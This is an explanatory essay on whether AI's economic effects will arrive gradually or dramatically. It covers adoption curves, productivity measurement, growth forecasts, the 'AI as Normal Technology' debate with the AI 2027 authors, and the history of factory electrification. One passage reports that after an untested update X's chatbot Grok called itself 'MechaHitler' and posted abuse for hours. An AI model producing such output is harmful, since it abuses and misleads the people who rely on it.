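# Will AI's Effects Be Gradual or Dramatic? The Evidence on How Fast AI Spreads

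## What gradual and dramatic mean in this debate

Economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about how fast AI will change the economy and everyday life. Gradualists expect its large effects to unfold over decades, because people and organisations take up new technology slowly. Proponents of the rapid-change view expect AI to transform the economy or society within years. The debate is mostly about large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can now write software, answer questions and work through long tasks with little supervision.

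Both sides can find support in the events of late 2026. Those who expect dramatic effects can point to mathematics. In September the AI company OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with its model Claude, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Those who expect gradual effects can point to the economy. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, according to HRD America's report on the month's jobs figures, and only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Both numbers are lower than one might expect when AI can help solve such hard problems.

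### Four questions

The puzzle seems less strange when we separate four questions: how fast AI's effects arrive, how large they become, how evenly they are distributed, and how visible they are in official statistics. People who argue over "gradual" and "dramatic" are often answering different questions.

Speed and size are the pair that people confuse most often, and farming is a good example of why they differ. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the figures in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026): 250 years ago 90 percent of Americans lived on farms, and now the share is in the low single digits. Averaged over the whole period, that is a fall of about a third of a percentage point a year, which hardly anyone would have noticed from one year to the next. It still emptied the countryside and changed what nearly everyone does for a living. (Amodei brings up farming in order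 to argue that AI will be different, but the example stands.)

A person who expects AI to take fifty years to spread can still expect its effects to be large. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks AI will be both slow and enormous. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), he writes that the industry is in the first five years of a 50-year diffusion process, part of a revolution that could take a century. He also reports that during several weeks away for his wedding, he used AI only for search and for a seating chart. AI could also spread quickly and have little effect. If every office worker installed an AI app next month and it saved each of them five minutes in a 40-hour week, adoption would be almost instantaneous, but output per hour would rise only once, by about 0.2 percent.

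How evenly AI's effects are spread is a separate matter. Lambert points to "Engels' pause", the years from 1790 to 1840 when output per person in Britain grew rapidly while working-class wages stagnated. Amodei expects something similar but worse. He said in an interview at Davos in January 2026 that very high growth together with high unemployment is "the signature of this technology" (PYMNTS, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth and Unemployment*). A milder unevenness may already be here. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, finds no material effect of AI on overall US unemployment but notes softer hiring of young workers in the occupations most open to automation (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*).

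Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output, can make AI's effects look larger or smaller than they are. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that statisticians count the huge outlays on AI equipment straight away, which can overstate AI's immediate contribution. But firms often record the cost of training models and refining datasets as a running expense rather than an investment, so the figures leave out part of what they are building. The figures may also understate the wider gains in productivity.

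### From invention to diffusion

A technology passes through several stages before it changes an economy. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2025), an essay by two Princeton computer scientists who expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, distinguishes four. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods or models that make new capabilities possible. *Innovation* is the development of products and applications that use AI. *Adoption* is a person's or organisation's decision to use the technology. *Diffusion* is its spread through the economy, including the changes in work, law and organisation that make it productive. Narayanan illustrates the sequence in slides on the same argument: the language model is the invention, a code editor with built-in AI is the innovation, individuals who make simple apps with it are the early adopters, and the later adaptation might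 be software that each person tailors to an extreme degree.

The evidence from late 2026 concerns different stages. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about invention. The share of businesses that use AI measures adoption, but only crudely, because a firm where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as a firm that has reorganized its work around AI. Unemployment would respond mainly to diffusion.

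Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve. A few users start, others copy them, growth is fastest around the middle, and it tails off as the technology runs out of people who want it. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

share of users at time t = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here K is the ceiling, r sets the speed and m is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling. K has little effect on the early part of the curve, so a steep early rise is good evidence of how fast a technology is spreading but poor evidence of how widely it will eventually be used. Suppose 1 percent of firms use each of two technologies, both grow by a little over 60 percent in the first year, and one will end up in 90 percent of firms and the other in 30. After three years their shares are 4.3 and 4.0 percent, a gap too small for most surveys to detect. After twelve years they are 74 and 28 percent.

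Both camps mostly accept that AI is at least a *general-purpose technology*, one that people use across most of the economy and that prompts further inventions, as electricity and the computer did. Each use of such a technology has its own S-curve, because each needs its own products and adopters. The curve for programming may be nearly complete when the curve for hospitals has barely begun.

### Two measures of productivity

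Economists look for the effects of a technology mainly in productivity, and they measure it in two ways. *Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. *Total factor productivity* is output per unit of labour and capital combined, where capital means machines, buildings and software. A standard approximation connects them:

growth of labour productivity = growth of total factor productivity + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour worked)

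The difference matters when companies are investing heavily in data centres. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from an economy in which labour receives 60 percent of income and capital 40 percent. If capital per hour grew by 5 percent in that economy, labour productivity would rise by 2 percent even if nobody had found a better way of doing anything. Two economists can therefore publish quite different "productivity effects" of AI even when they agree on the facts.

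### What a growth rate implies

Predictions about AI often use annual growth rates, which are hard to judge intuitively. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) suggest first deciding how much richer people will be in, say, 15 years, and then calculating the rate. If output multiplies by M over T years, the annual rate is M^(1/T) − 1. Doubling in 15 years requires 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7 percent a year. A tenfold rise requires 10^(1/15) − 1, or 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make the economy a hundred times its present size.

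| Annual growth | Size of the economy after 15 years | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (roughly today's rate) | 1.3 times | 35 |
| 4.7 percent | 2 times | 15 |
| 10 percent | 4.2 times | 7.3 |
| 15 percent | 8.1 times | 5.0 |
| 16.6 percent | 10 times | 4.5 |
| 30 percent | 51 times | 2.6 |

Growth would not jump to its new rate immediately, and Moll and Imas point out that a slow start means growth must be faster later. If the economy grew 2 percent a year for the first five years, it would have to grow almost 25 percent a year over the next ten to reach ten times its starting size by year 15.

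### The dramatic predictions

Amodei made the best-known prediction about jobs in May 2025, in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, which means by May 2030 at the latest. He repeated the claim about jobs in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he also recalled his earlier suggestion that sustained economic growth of 10 to 20 percent a year may be possible. Moll and Imas report that he put the growth rate at something like 10 to 15 percent in a New York Times interview in February 2026.

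In that interview, he based his reasoning about growth, preserved in Sozai's transcript, on Anthropic's revenue, which was rising tenfold a year. He reasoned that a few more tenfold rises across the industry would bring in a trillion dollars a year, in an economy of 20 to 30 trillion, and that this alone would add several points to growth. The step from revenue to growth is shaky because AI revenue can replace other spending. If a bank buys an AI model and cancels another software contract, it has moved spending from one supplier to another, and the country's output has not risen by the price of the model.

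On jobs, Amodei argues that AI differs from earlier machines in speed and breadth. Displaced farmhands could move to factory work, but a system that matches people's general mental abilities will also be good at whatever new jobs appear. He accepts that some organisations will take years to adopt AI, and says this is why his range extends to five years even though he expects the technology to be ready sooner. In his view, though, slow adoption only delays the effect on jobs, because start-ups will either help slower organisations adopt AI or put them out of business. Lichtenberg records that in May 2026 Amodei was describing automation as a multiplier, with workers doing ten times as much of the tenth of the job left to them, but that a month later he was again warning of lasting job losses.

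Amodei's original scenario had the economy growing at 10 percent a year with a fifth of people out of work. When CNN (2025) covered it, the labour economist Aaron Sojourner objected that this would take a 30 percent jump in labour productivity. If output rises by a tenth while the employed share of the workforce falls from 96 to 80 percent, output per worker rises by about 32 percent. If the change were spread over five years, productivity would still have to grow by about 14 percent a year, because output would keep growing during that time. Sojourner compared this with the 1980s and 1990s, when computers spread through offices and labour productivity grew by 2 to 3 percent.

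Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in June 2024. In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the path to superhuman AI, he wrote that economic growth could reach 30 percent a year and beyond, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". He argues that this growth would come from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. Automated researchers would first speed up AI itself, then solve robotics, and the robots would build factories that build more robots. Aschenbrenner agrees with economists that unautomated tasks can hold back everything else, but argues that only one small part of the economy, AI research, needs to be fully automated before the rest follows. He concedes that regulation and public resistance may slow the growth of measured GDP.

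These are mostly statements about what could happen, without probabilities, so they are hard to score. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) reports a more exact forecast of the first step from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gives a 60 percent chance that AI crosses the threshold of recursive self-improvement by 2028.

### The gradualist positions

Gradualists differ in what they expect. Narayanan and Kapoor expect an impact on the scale of electricity or the internet, arriving as fast as institutions can absorb it. Moll and Imas accept that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a far more reasonable baseline than 10 percent for the next 10 to 15 years. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. McCrory does not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment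 by mid-2027, though he allows that self-improving AI could change this later. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), most of the economists whose forecasts Tom Cunningham has collected put growth with AI below 3 percent a year.

Moll and Imas hold a noticeably different view from those economists. Growth of 4 to 5 percent would be more than double the present rate, and if the economy doubled in 15 years, most people living through it would find the change dramatic.

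### Why no single kind of evidence is enough

Argument has done little to close the gap. Asterisk describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The superforecasters' median answer was 5 percent and the experts' was 25 percent. The two groups then shared their reasoning and were rewarded for understanding each other. Afterwards, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent and the experts' did not change. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposed views spent 20 to 80 hours each on the other side's arguments, and their forecasts did not converge. Asterisk's explanation is that the arguments are weak, so people reasonably rely on the expectations they started with.

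Evidence from the world should be better, but each kind has a limitation. The histories of electricity and computers cover adoption from first sale to saturation, but those technologies could not improve themselves. Economic models can project the future, but their results depend heavily on the modeller's assumptions. Using a single model, Korinek and colleagues get less than half a percentage point of extra growth by 2030 under one set of assumptions and growth of 15 percent a year under another. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* describes two well-known 2024 papers that apply the same formula for total factor productivity and reach very different conclusions.

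Auditors who examine AI systems in use can find out whether a product works as advertised, but only for the products they examine. Controlled experiments can isolate how AI affects a worker's speed or accuracy on a given task, but the experimenter has usually given participants the tool, so the results don't show how soon other people will adopt it. Researchers can learn from surveys and usage logs who uses AI and how often, but little about whether the work got better.

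Payroll records, unlike national unemployment figures, are detailed enough to track young programmers or customer-service staff month by month. But they don't show why an employer stopped hiring, and the reason may be interest rates or overhiring two years earlier rather than AI. National accounts cover the whole economy but have the distortions that the IMF describes. Case reports from single occupations can explain why adoption is fast or slow, which aggregate data can't, but they are also the easiest evidence to cherry-pick. Someone who looks only at radiology will reach the opposite view of the technology from someone who looks only at programming. Forecasts address the future directly, but their value depends on how accurate earlier forecasts were.

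## The argument that institutions set the pace

The best-known case for the gradualist view is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They use the word "normal" to describe AI as it is now, to predict how it will develop, and to recommend that people treat it as a tool they can and should keep under control. They offer the prediction as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

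Mixing prediction with recommendation makes the argument harder to test. Hospitals may adopt AI slowly because they cannot go faster, or because managers and regulators have chosen to go slowly, a choice they could reverse. *Lab vs. Life*, a close reading that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, reduces the essay to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so generally intelligent that it stops following the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is for people to keep supervising AI and paying for other safety measures, even as more capable systems make it tempting to stop.

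### A speed limit at every stage

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that something slows AI at each of their four stages, from invention to diffusion. Narayanan told the technology publisher O'Reilly that adoption works differently from capability, because it depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models. In his slides for the World Bank, he gives each stage its own speed limit and kind of evidence.

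| Stage | What slows it | How researchers track it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Herding around popular ideas | Benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) |
| Innovation | The last mile of product development; the gap between capability and reliability | Uplift studies (experiments on how much a tool helps its users) |
| Adoption | Learning curves; safety | Surveys |
| Diffusion | Changes to organisations, laws and norms | Economic indicators |

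Herding is the least convincing of these limits. The number of machine-learning papers doubles in under two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that new ideas appear nearly that fast. They point out that the field neglected neural networks for decades, though all of today's language models are built on them. They also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that produce the most papers. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the fullest reply to the essay, grants that conformity might one day hold back AI research, as it might any research. So far it has not done much harm. Nearly the whole field has concentrated on one design, the transformer, for most of a decade, and in that time language models have gone from completing sentences to proving theorems.

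A better reason for products to lag behind models is that a model able to do something may not do it dependably. Narayanan explained this capability-reliability gap in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his July keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, scores 70 percent on a test. If it succeeds at the same 70 percent of tasks every time, a company can give it those tasks and keep the rest. If it fails at random three times in ten on any task, someone has to check everything it does. None of the agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined could distinguish between these two cases. The team then measured reliability separately in models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years. Accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

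People also need time to learn a tool, and they are slower to trust one where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also distrust headline figures on AI use by the wider public. *Lab vs. Life* quotes their observation that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

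Diffusion is the slowest stage. Narayanan said in the keynote that factory owners took 40 years to learn how to lay out a factory for electric power. He thinks the equivalent process for AI has not really started, even in software. Diffusion can also stall. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the consequences of failing to modernise it are enormous.

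### Why AI has to learn from use

The argument so far explains why adoption lags behind invention, but not why invention itself should slow down. Laboratories could keep producing better models while everyone else caught up. One might even expect the product stage to disappear, because each more general kind of AI makes new applications easier to build. Narayanan and Kapoor call this progression a "ladder of generality". An AI at the top of the ladder would do everything without any product development.

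They answer that adoption and invention form a feedback loop. AI increasingly needs information that only real use can produce, so slow adoption delays the next invention. They compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. As each system improves, it can practise in harder conditions, which produces better data for improving it further. AlphaZero needed a few hours, while the cars have needed more than two decades. AlphaZero could lose games without hurting anyone, but a car crash can kill someone, so engineers can make each round of road testing only somewhat harder than the last.

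In his World Bank slides, Narayanan says that learning from the internet is over and AI now has to learn by doing. Much of what it has yet to learn is not on the internet. Firms keep some of it as trade secrets, and nobody has written down much of the rest, such as how a particular office handles an awkward client. To discover things that no human knows, AI will often have to experiment on people or organisations, for example in drug trials or economic policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably will not allow such experiments to multiply quickly, and should not.

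The loop is much shorter in some fields than in others. An AI can run and test its own code thousands of times overnight, and a computer can check a mathematical proof without risk to anybody. The essay accepts that it has become easy to develop AI for games and translation. The argument therefore implies fast progress wherever a machine can check its own work and slow progress elsewhere. The contrast in late 2026 between famous proofs and a barely changed labour market fits this argument, but it also fits the rapid-change view if the labour market is the next thing to change.

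### Limits that better AI does not remove

The Narayanan and Kapoor guide depends most on the claim that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so no system can remove them by improving its own design. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a new kind of AI takes two years to invent, three to turn into products, five to reach most of its users and twenty to reorganise an industry around. If research became ten times faster, the whole process would take just over twenty-eight years instead of thirty.

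That result assumes that the other three figures stay the same however capable the AI becomes. Narayanan defends this assumption in the keynote with an example from medicine. Even if an AI proposed a cancer drug tomorrow, the clinical trials would often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. He also argues that some tasks limit how well any intelligence can perform. Chaos theory, for example, rules out a precise weather forecast a year ahead. He believes that a surprising number of tasks have such limits and that people already perform near them. The 2025 essay suggests two, forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests, and predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better at either than trained people, especially those who work in teams with simple software.

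Delays and ceilings are different kinds of limit, and the evidence for delays is stronger. Few people dispute that drug trials are slow, but it is much less clear that human forecasters have nearly reached a ceiling, since nobody knows where that ceiling is.

### How the thesis has developed

Many readers took "normal" to mean unimportant. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the essay's second sentence compares AI to electricity, and that powerful technologies from the car to social media have had effects nobody foresaw. AI companions, and the "AI psychosis" that people blame on flattering chatbots, have already surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many expected did not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor said the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology".

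Some critics still object to calling AI "normal". *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the points about benchmarks, reliability and slow diffusion, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. That claim is about the size of AI's effects and doesn't address how fast they will come.

The guide also calls the thesis "almost tautological" and a very weak claim, because it is only that people should think about AI as they do about other powerful general-purpose technologies. The authors were puzzled that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had won them converts. Their argument never assumed that capabilities would stop improving, so the quality of one model should not strengthen or weaken it. This is consistent, but it means fewer findings could prove them wrong. The most obvious would be fast diffusion, with whole industries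 reorganising around AI in five years instead of thirty. In a footnote, they say they are also more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement.

By July 2026 the point in that footnote had become a main part of the argument. Narayanan told his keynote audience that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects look very different from its past ones, and he gave recursive self-improvement as the example. The guide had said that the thesis holds even if AI improves itself. Narayanan still doubts that self-improvement would have sudden effects outside the laboratory.

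The most recent version of this argument comes from the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The founders place themselves between two groups. Technological determinists, among whom they count many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics, expect superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to remove every bottleneck. Defenders of existing institutions recognise the bottlenecks but want technology to fit around professions and rules as they are. STABL's founders want to reform the institutions. In their view, someone who points out that clinical trials will delay new drugs should go on to ask whether computer simulation could replace part of the testing.

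If reformers can shorten drug trials, then the pace that institutions set can change, and the figure of 10 to 15 years reflects current rules and methods rather than a fixed property of medicine. The more STABL succeeds, the sooner AI's effects will arrive. The lab also plans to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, which the original essay hardly discussed.

### Bold adopters and individual users

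The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, wrote the group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the reply point by point because they felt it didn't address their argument, so the gradualist answers below come mostly from the guide and the keynote.

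Alexander's first complaint is that Narayanan and Kapoor studied hospitals and courts, which are the most cautious adopters, although the boldest adopters determine how fast a technology spreads. His example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In the summer of 2025, X released an untested update, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X briefly withdrew Grok, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that such boldness might spread because start-ups, lightly regulated countries and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could outcompete everyone else.

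Competition can push organizations to adopt AI where customers can leave. A software firm that refuses to use AI may lose clients to one that does, but a hospital will not lose patients to an unlicensed rival, and a criminal court has no competitors. So bold adopters probably set the pace in software, media and much of office work, but probably not in the fields from which Narayanan and Kapoor took their examples.

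The second complaint is that individuals no longer wait for their institutions. Installing a tool that predicts sepsis required a hospital to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its doctors, but a doctor can get a chatbot's opinion by opening a browser. The AI Futures Project cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Alexander, a doctor, finds the 76 percent figure believable.

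Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures measure who has tried AI, but what matters is how long people use it and for what. A survey by the American Medical Association also found that most doctors use AI, but it counted the transcription of dictated notes. Only about 12 percent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The difference between 12 and 76 percent is so large that the wording of the questions must matter a great deal, and neither number is persuasive by itself. Usage data from ChatGPT is harder to dismiss. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its more powerful "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day.

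Alexander disputes that hours of use are the right measure. He says people spend a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it has changed shopping. He also mentions the suspicion that White House staff took the formula for the 2025 tariffs from a chatbot, which would mean that a single session affected world trade. The government denies that they did.

He is right that brief use of AI can have large consequences, but that doesn't support the case for fast growth. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT may make fewer mistakes but still see the same number of patients. For the doctor to see more patients, the clinic would have to change its schedule, its staffing and perhaps its insurance, which the doctor can't do alone.

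### Laboratories, government and the military

The AI Futures Project can accept much of this argument because its scenario depends mainly on adoption by the AI laboratories, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. The laboratories face little regulation, understand AI better than anyone and already use their own latest models. In one survey, 51 percent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, more than a year earlier than it does in the scenario.

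A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* gives the gradualist answer that owning the best model is not enough if it sits on a laboratory's server. Getting it into military, government or corporate use involves a lot of friction, and a contract or an app on a phone is an early step. But this answer hardly applies to the first adopter on the list, a laboratory that uses AI to do AI research, because that work happens on the server.

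Narayanan and Kapoor's essay leaves out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, which is a real gap in their argument. Alexander objects that an argument about limits on deployment cannot leave out the institution most likely to override them, especially when it buys its AI from the same companies as everyone else. In the Capitalisn't episode *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI with Arvind Narayanan*, a host asked whether an arms race with China could override the usual limits, and Narayanan said it was "absolutely something to worry about". He thinks talk of a Manhattan Project for AI is misguided, but governments may not take that advice.

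### Whether faster learning removes the limit

Alexander disputes the feedback loop argument using its main example, self-driving cars. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. He argues that if self-driving cars needed two decades, it is because present AI learns little from each example, and future AI need not share that limit. He sees no reason why this efficiency with data should stop at the human level. An efficient enough learner might even pick up society's unwritten rules from the several hundred million conversations people have with ChatGPT every day.

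In a comment on the AI Futures Project post, a reader who has taught adults to ride motorcycles objected that his pupils do not seem to learn from examples at all. They lean and steer correctly without instruction and cannot explain how, which suggests that evolution had already supplied most of the skill. If so, the teenager's twenty hours build on millions of years of preparation. That makes the comparison less encouraging for AI, though engineers might still find another route.

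Even a perfect learner would still be delayed by reliability checks and by the wait for trial results. To be 95 percent sure that a machine fails less than once in a million uses, an inspector has to watch about three million uses without a single failure, however quickly the machine learned. A trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes five years. Alexander could fairly reply that governments license teenagers to drive after one short test. But governments have seen how millions of earlier teenagers drove, and a new kind of AI has no such record.

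### The argument from self-improvement

The AI Futures Project considers all of these points secondary. It expects AI to enter recursive self-improvement between 2027 and 2035. The group argues that once a laboratory has superintelligence, it can use it on the remaining bottlenecks, for example to plan the refitting of factories or persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. All four figures in the thirty-year example above would then shrink together.

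Invented numbers can show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose AI's capability doubles after twelve months of research, and each doubling makes the next round of research 20 percent shorter. The rounds then take 12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on. Their total never exceeds 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so capability doubles without limit within five years. Now suppose every round also needs 24 months of real-world use, which greater intelligence cannot shorten. Capability then doubles only three times in ten years, and it would double only five times even if the research took no time. The pace therefore depends on how much of each round has to happen outside the laboratory, and nobody has a good measurement of that for research on AI itself.

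The essay predicts that the automation of AI research will rise gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement arrives. Alexander agrees that there will be no such moment, but he compares his own continuous curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but dangerously steep.

He also rejects the idea of a ceiling near human level. Someone looking for the best possible forecaster in 1980 would have picked a professional pundit. Since then, researchers have identified superforecasters and learned to combine them into teams that do even better, and he sees no reason to think these teams are the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this supports their own view. People improve because their tools improve, and AI is one of those tools, so better AI also makes people better forecasters. This is a good answer as long as the person contributes something, but if the AI does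 as well alone, including a person only adds delay.

In the keynote, Narayanan challenged an earlier step in the argument. "Recursive self-improvement" could mean a program that tries thousands of small adjustments to a model and keeps the ones that work, which he says engineers have had for years. It could also mean replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas go into AI. He separates self-improvement from three achievements that people tend to assume will follow (humanlike AI, AI that can do most economically valuable work, and superintelligence) and argues that none of the four implies any other.

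He expects self-improvement to help most where a machine can check the result, as with speed and efficiency, and least with creativity. Language models seemed to him nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" of science. Four months later, a mathematician used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard to reconcile with that judgement. The proof does fit his expectation about checkable results, since mathematics is the field where checking is easiest.

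### What both camps accept

The two camps had meanwhile found more common ground than they expected. At a workshop in July 2025, participants from both sides spent two days looking for a strong disagreement about the near future and found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then drafted a joint essay, which the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams revised until all of them could sign it. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

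Both camps agree that AI is a normal technology until *strong AGI* (artificial general intelligence) exists. They describe strong AGI as something like "humans in the cloud", meaning AI that learns, adapts, works independently and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Until then, both camps expect that people whose tasks AI takes over can mostly switch to other tasks. They also expect that when AI automates part of a process, such as AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so the whole process speeds up only moderately. Industries would hand over work slowly, as they come to trust the systems and build what they need to use them. The *AI 2027* camp adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI.

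Both camps also say that strong AGI, if someone develops and deploys it within the next decade, would not be normal at all. Earlier machines left people other work to do, and the economy adjusted as workers moved into it. Strong AGI would, by definition, be better than people at moving into the new work too. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or no longer be useful.

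Given both statements, there is little left to dispute about whether hospitals are slow or Grok's owners are reckless. The camps mostly agree about what weaker AI will do and what strong AGI would do, so their disagreement must be about whether strong AGI will arrive within ten years. *AI 2027* says this is more likely than not. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

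A dispute about where capability comes from underlies those numbers. *AI 2027* argues that laboratories can build strong AGI by automating their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor describe it as a joint property of a system and its surroundings, which nobody can produce in a laboratory by making language models bigger. In their account, AI becomes able to do a lawyer's whole job only by working in law firms, under conditions that law firms and courts allow. The gradualist argument therefore gives institutions two roles, as slow users of capability and as one of its sources. The joint essay puts the second role to a much harder test, because institutions would not be a necessary source if strong AGI came out of a laboratory in 2030 having learned almost nothing from real use.

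The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, agrees that the debate now depends on whether AI can cover the full range of human ability, and he thinks it can. His method is to pay enough people to record themselves doing a job, then train the next model on the recordings. This would capture much of the unwritten knowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a barrier, without requiring law firms to reorganise. However, the recordings would not show what happens when someone tries a treatment or policy for the first time.

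The joint essay's wording is "developed and deployed", so deployment matters as well as capability. A company might build strong AGI, but regulators, unions or voters might refuse to let the AGI practise medicine or run a business. Narayanan said in July that an AI which owns companies and hires and fires people would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democratic government, even if it did exactly what its makers intended. He said preventing this will take policy and politics. The AI Futures Project expects competition, above all between the United States and China, to make such refusals hard to sustain.

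## What electricity and computers show about delay

The 40 years that Narayanan gives for the electric factory are the standard example in this debate. The economic historian Paul David made the example famous in a short 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer", which set out to explain why computers had not yet made the American economy noticeably more productive. (A dynamo is a generator, but David used the word for electric power in general.) He argued that electricity had been just as disappointing at the same age. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David's observation that someone in 1900 was about as many years from Edison's light bulb and first power stations as David was from the first memory chips and microprocessors. In 1900 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that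 drove factory machines.

### From one shaft to many motors

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes how a nineteenth-century factory usually drew its power from a single water wheel or steam engine. The wheel or engine turned metal shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts whatever order the work required. The shafts and belts ran all day even if only a few machines were in use. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

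When electric motors arrived in the 1880s, most factory owners put one large motor where the steam engine had stood and left everything else alone. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through belts and shafts. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the work inside did not change.

The savings were small because fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost. Some factories went further and adopted group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and short shaft. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. Even where fuel was 3 percent of the cost, a 25 percent cut saved only 0.75 percent of the total.

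The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest load, so a factory needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive. But because wires now carried the power to each machine, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. Cranes could travel through space that belts had filled, and a department could expand while production continued. Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University reported in 1901 that, in manufacturers' experience, electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. His informants were early enthusiasts, so the typical factory probably gained less, but the new layout was still clearly worth far more than the savings on coal.

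### Why it took forty years

The early figures in this table come from David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, and the later ones come from Devine.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving US factory machines |
|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5 percent |
| 1899 | about 5 percent |
| 1904 | 11 percent |
| 1909 | 25 percent |
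| 1919 | 53 percent |
| 1929 | 78 percent |

These shares include motors that only turned the old shafts. Nobody collected figures on unit drive, but Devine infers from engineers' debates and the design of machine tools that it became the usual arrangement only after the First World War. Productivity growth in US manufacturing rose sharply at the same time. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, estimate that total factor productivity grew 0.2 percent a year from 1909 to 1919 and 5.3 percent a year from 1919 to 1929.

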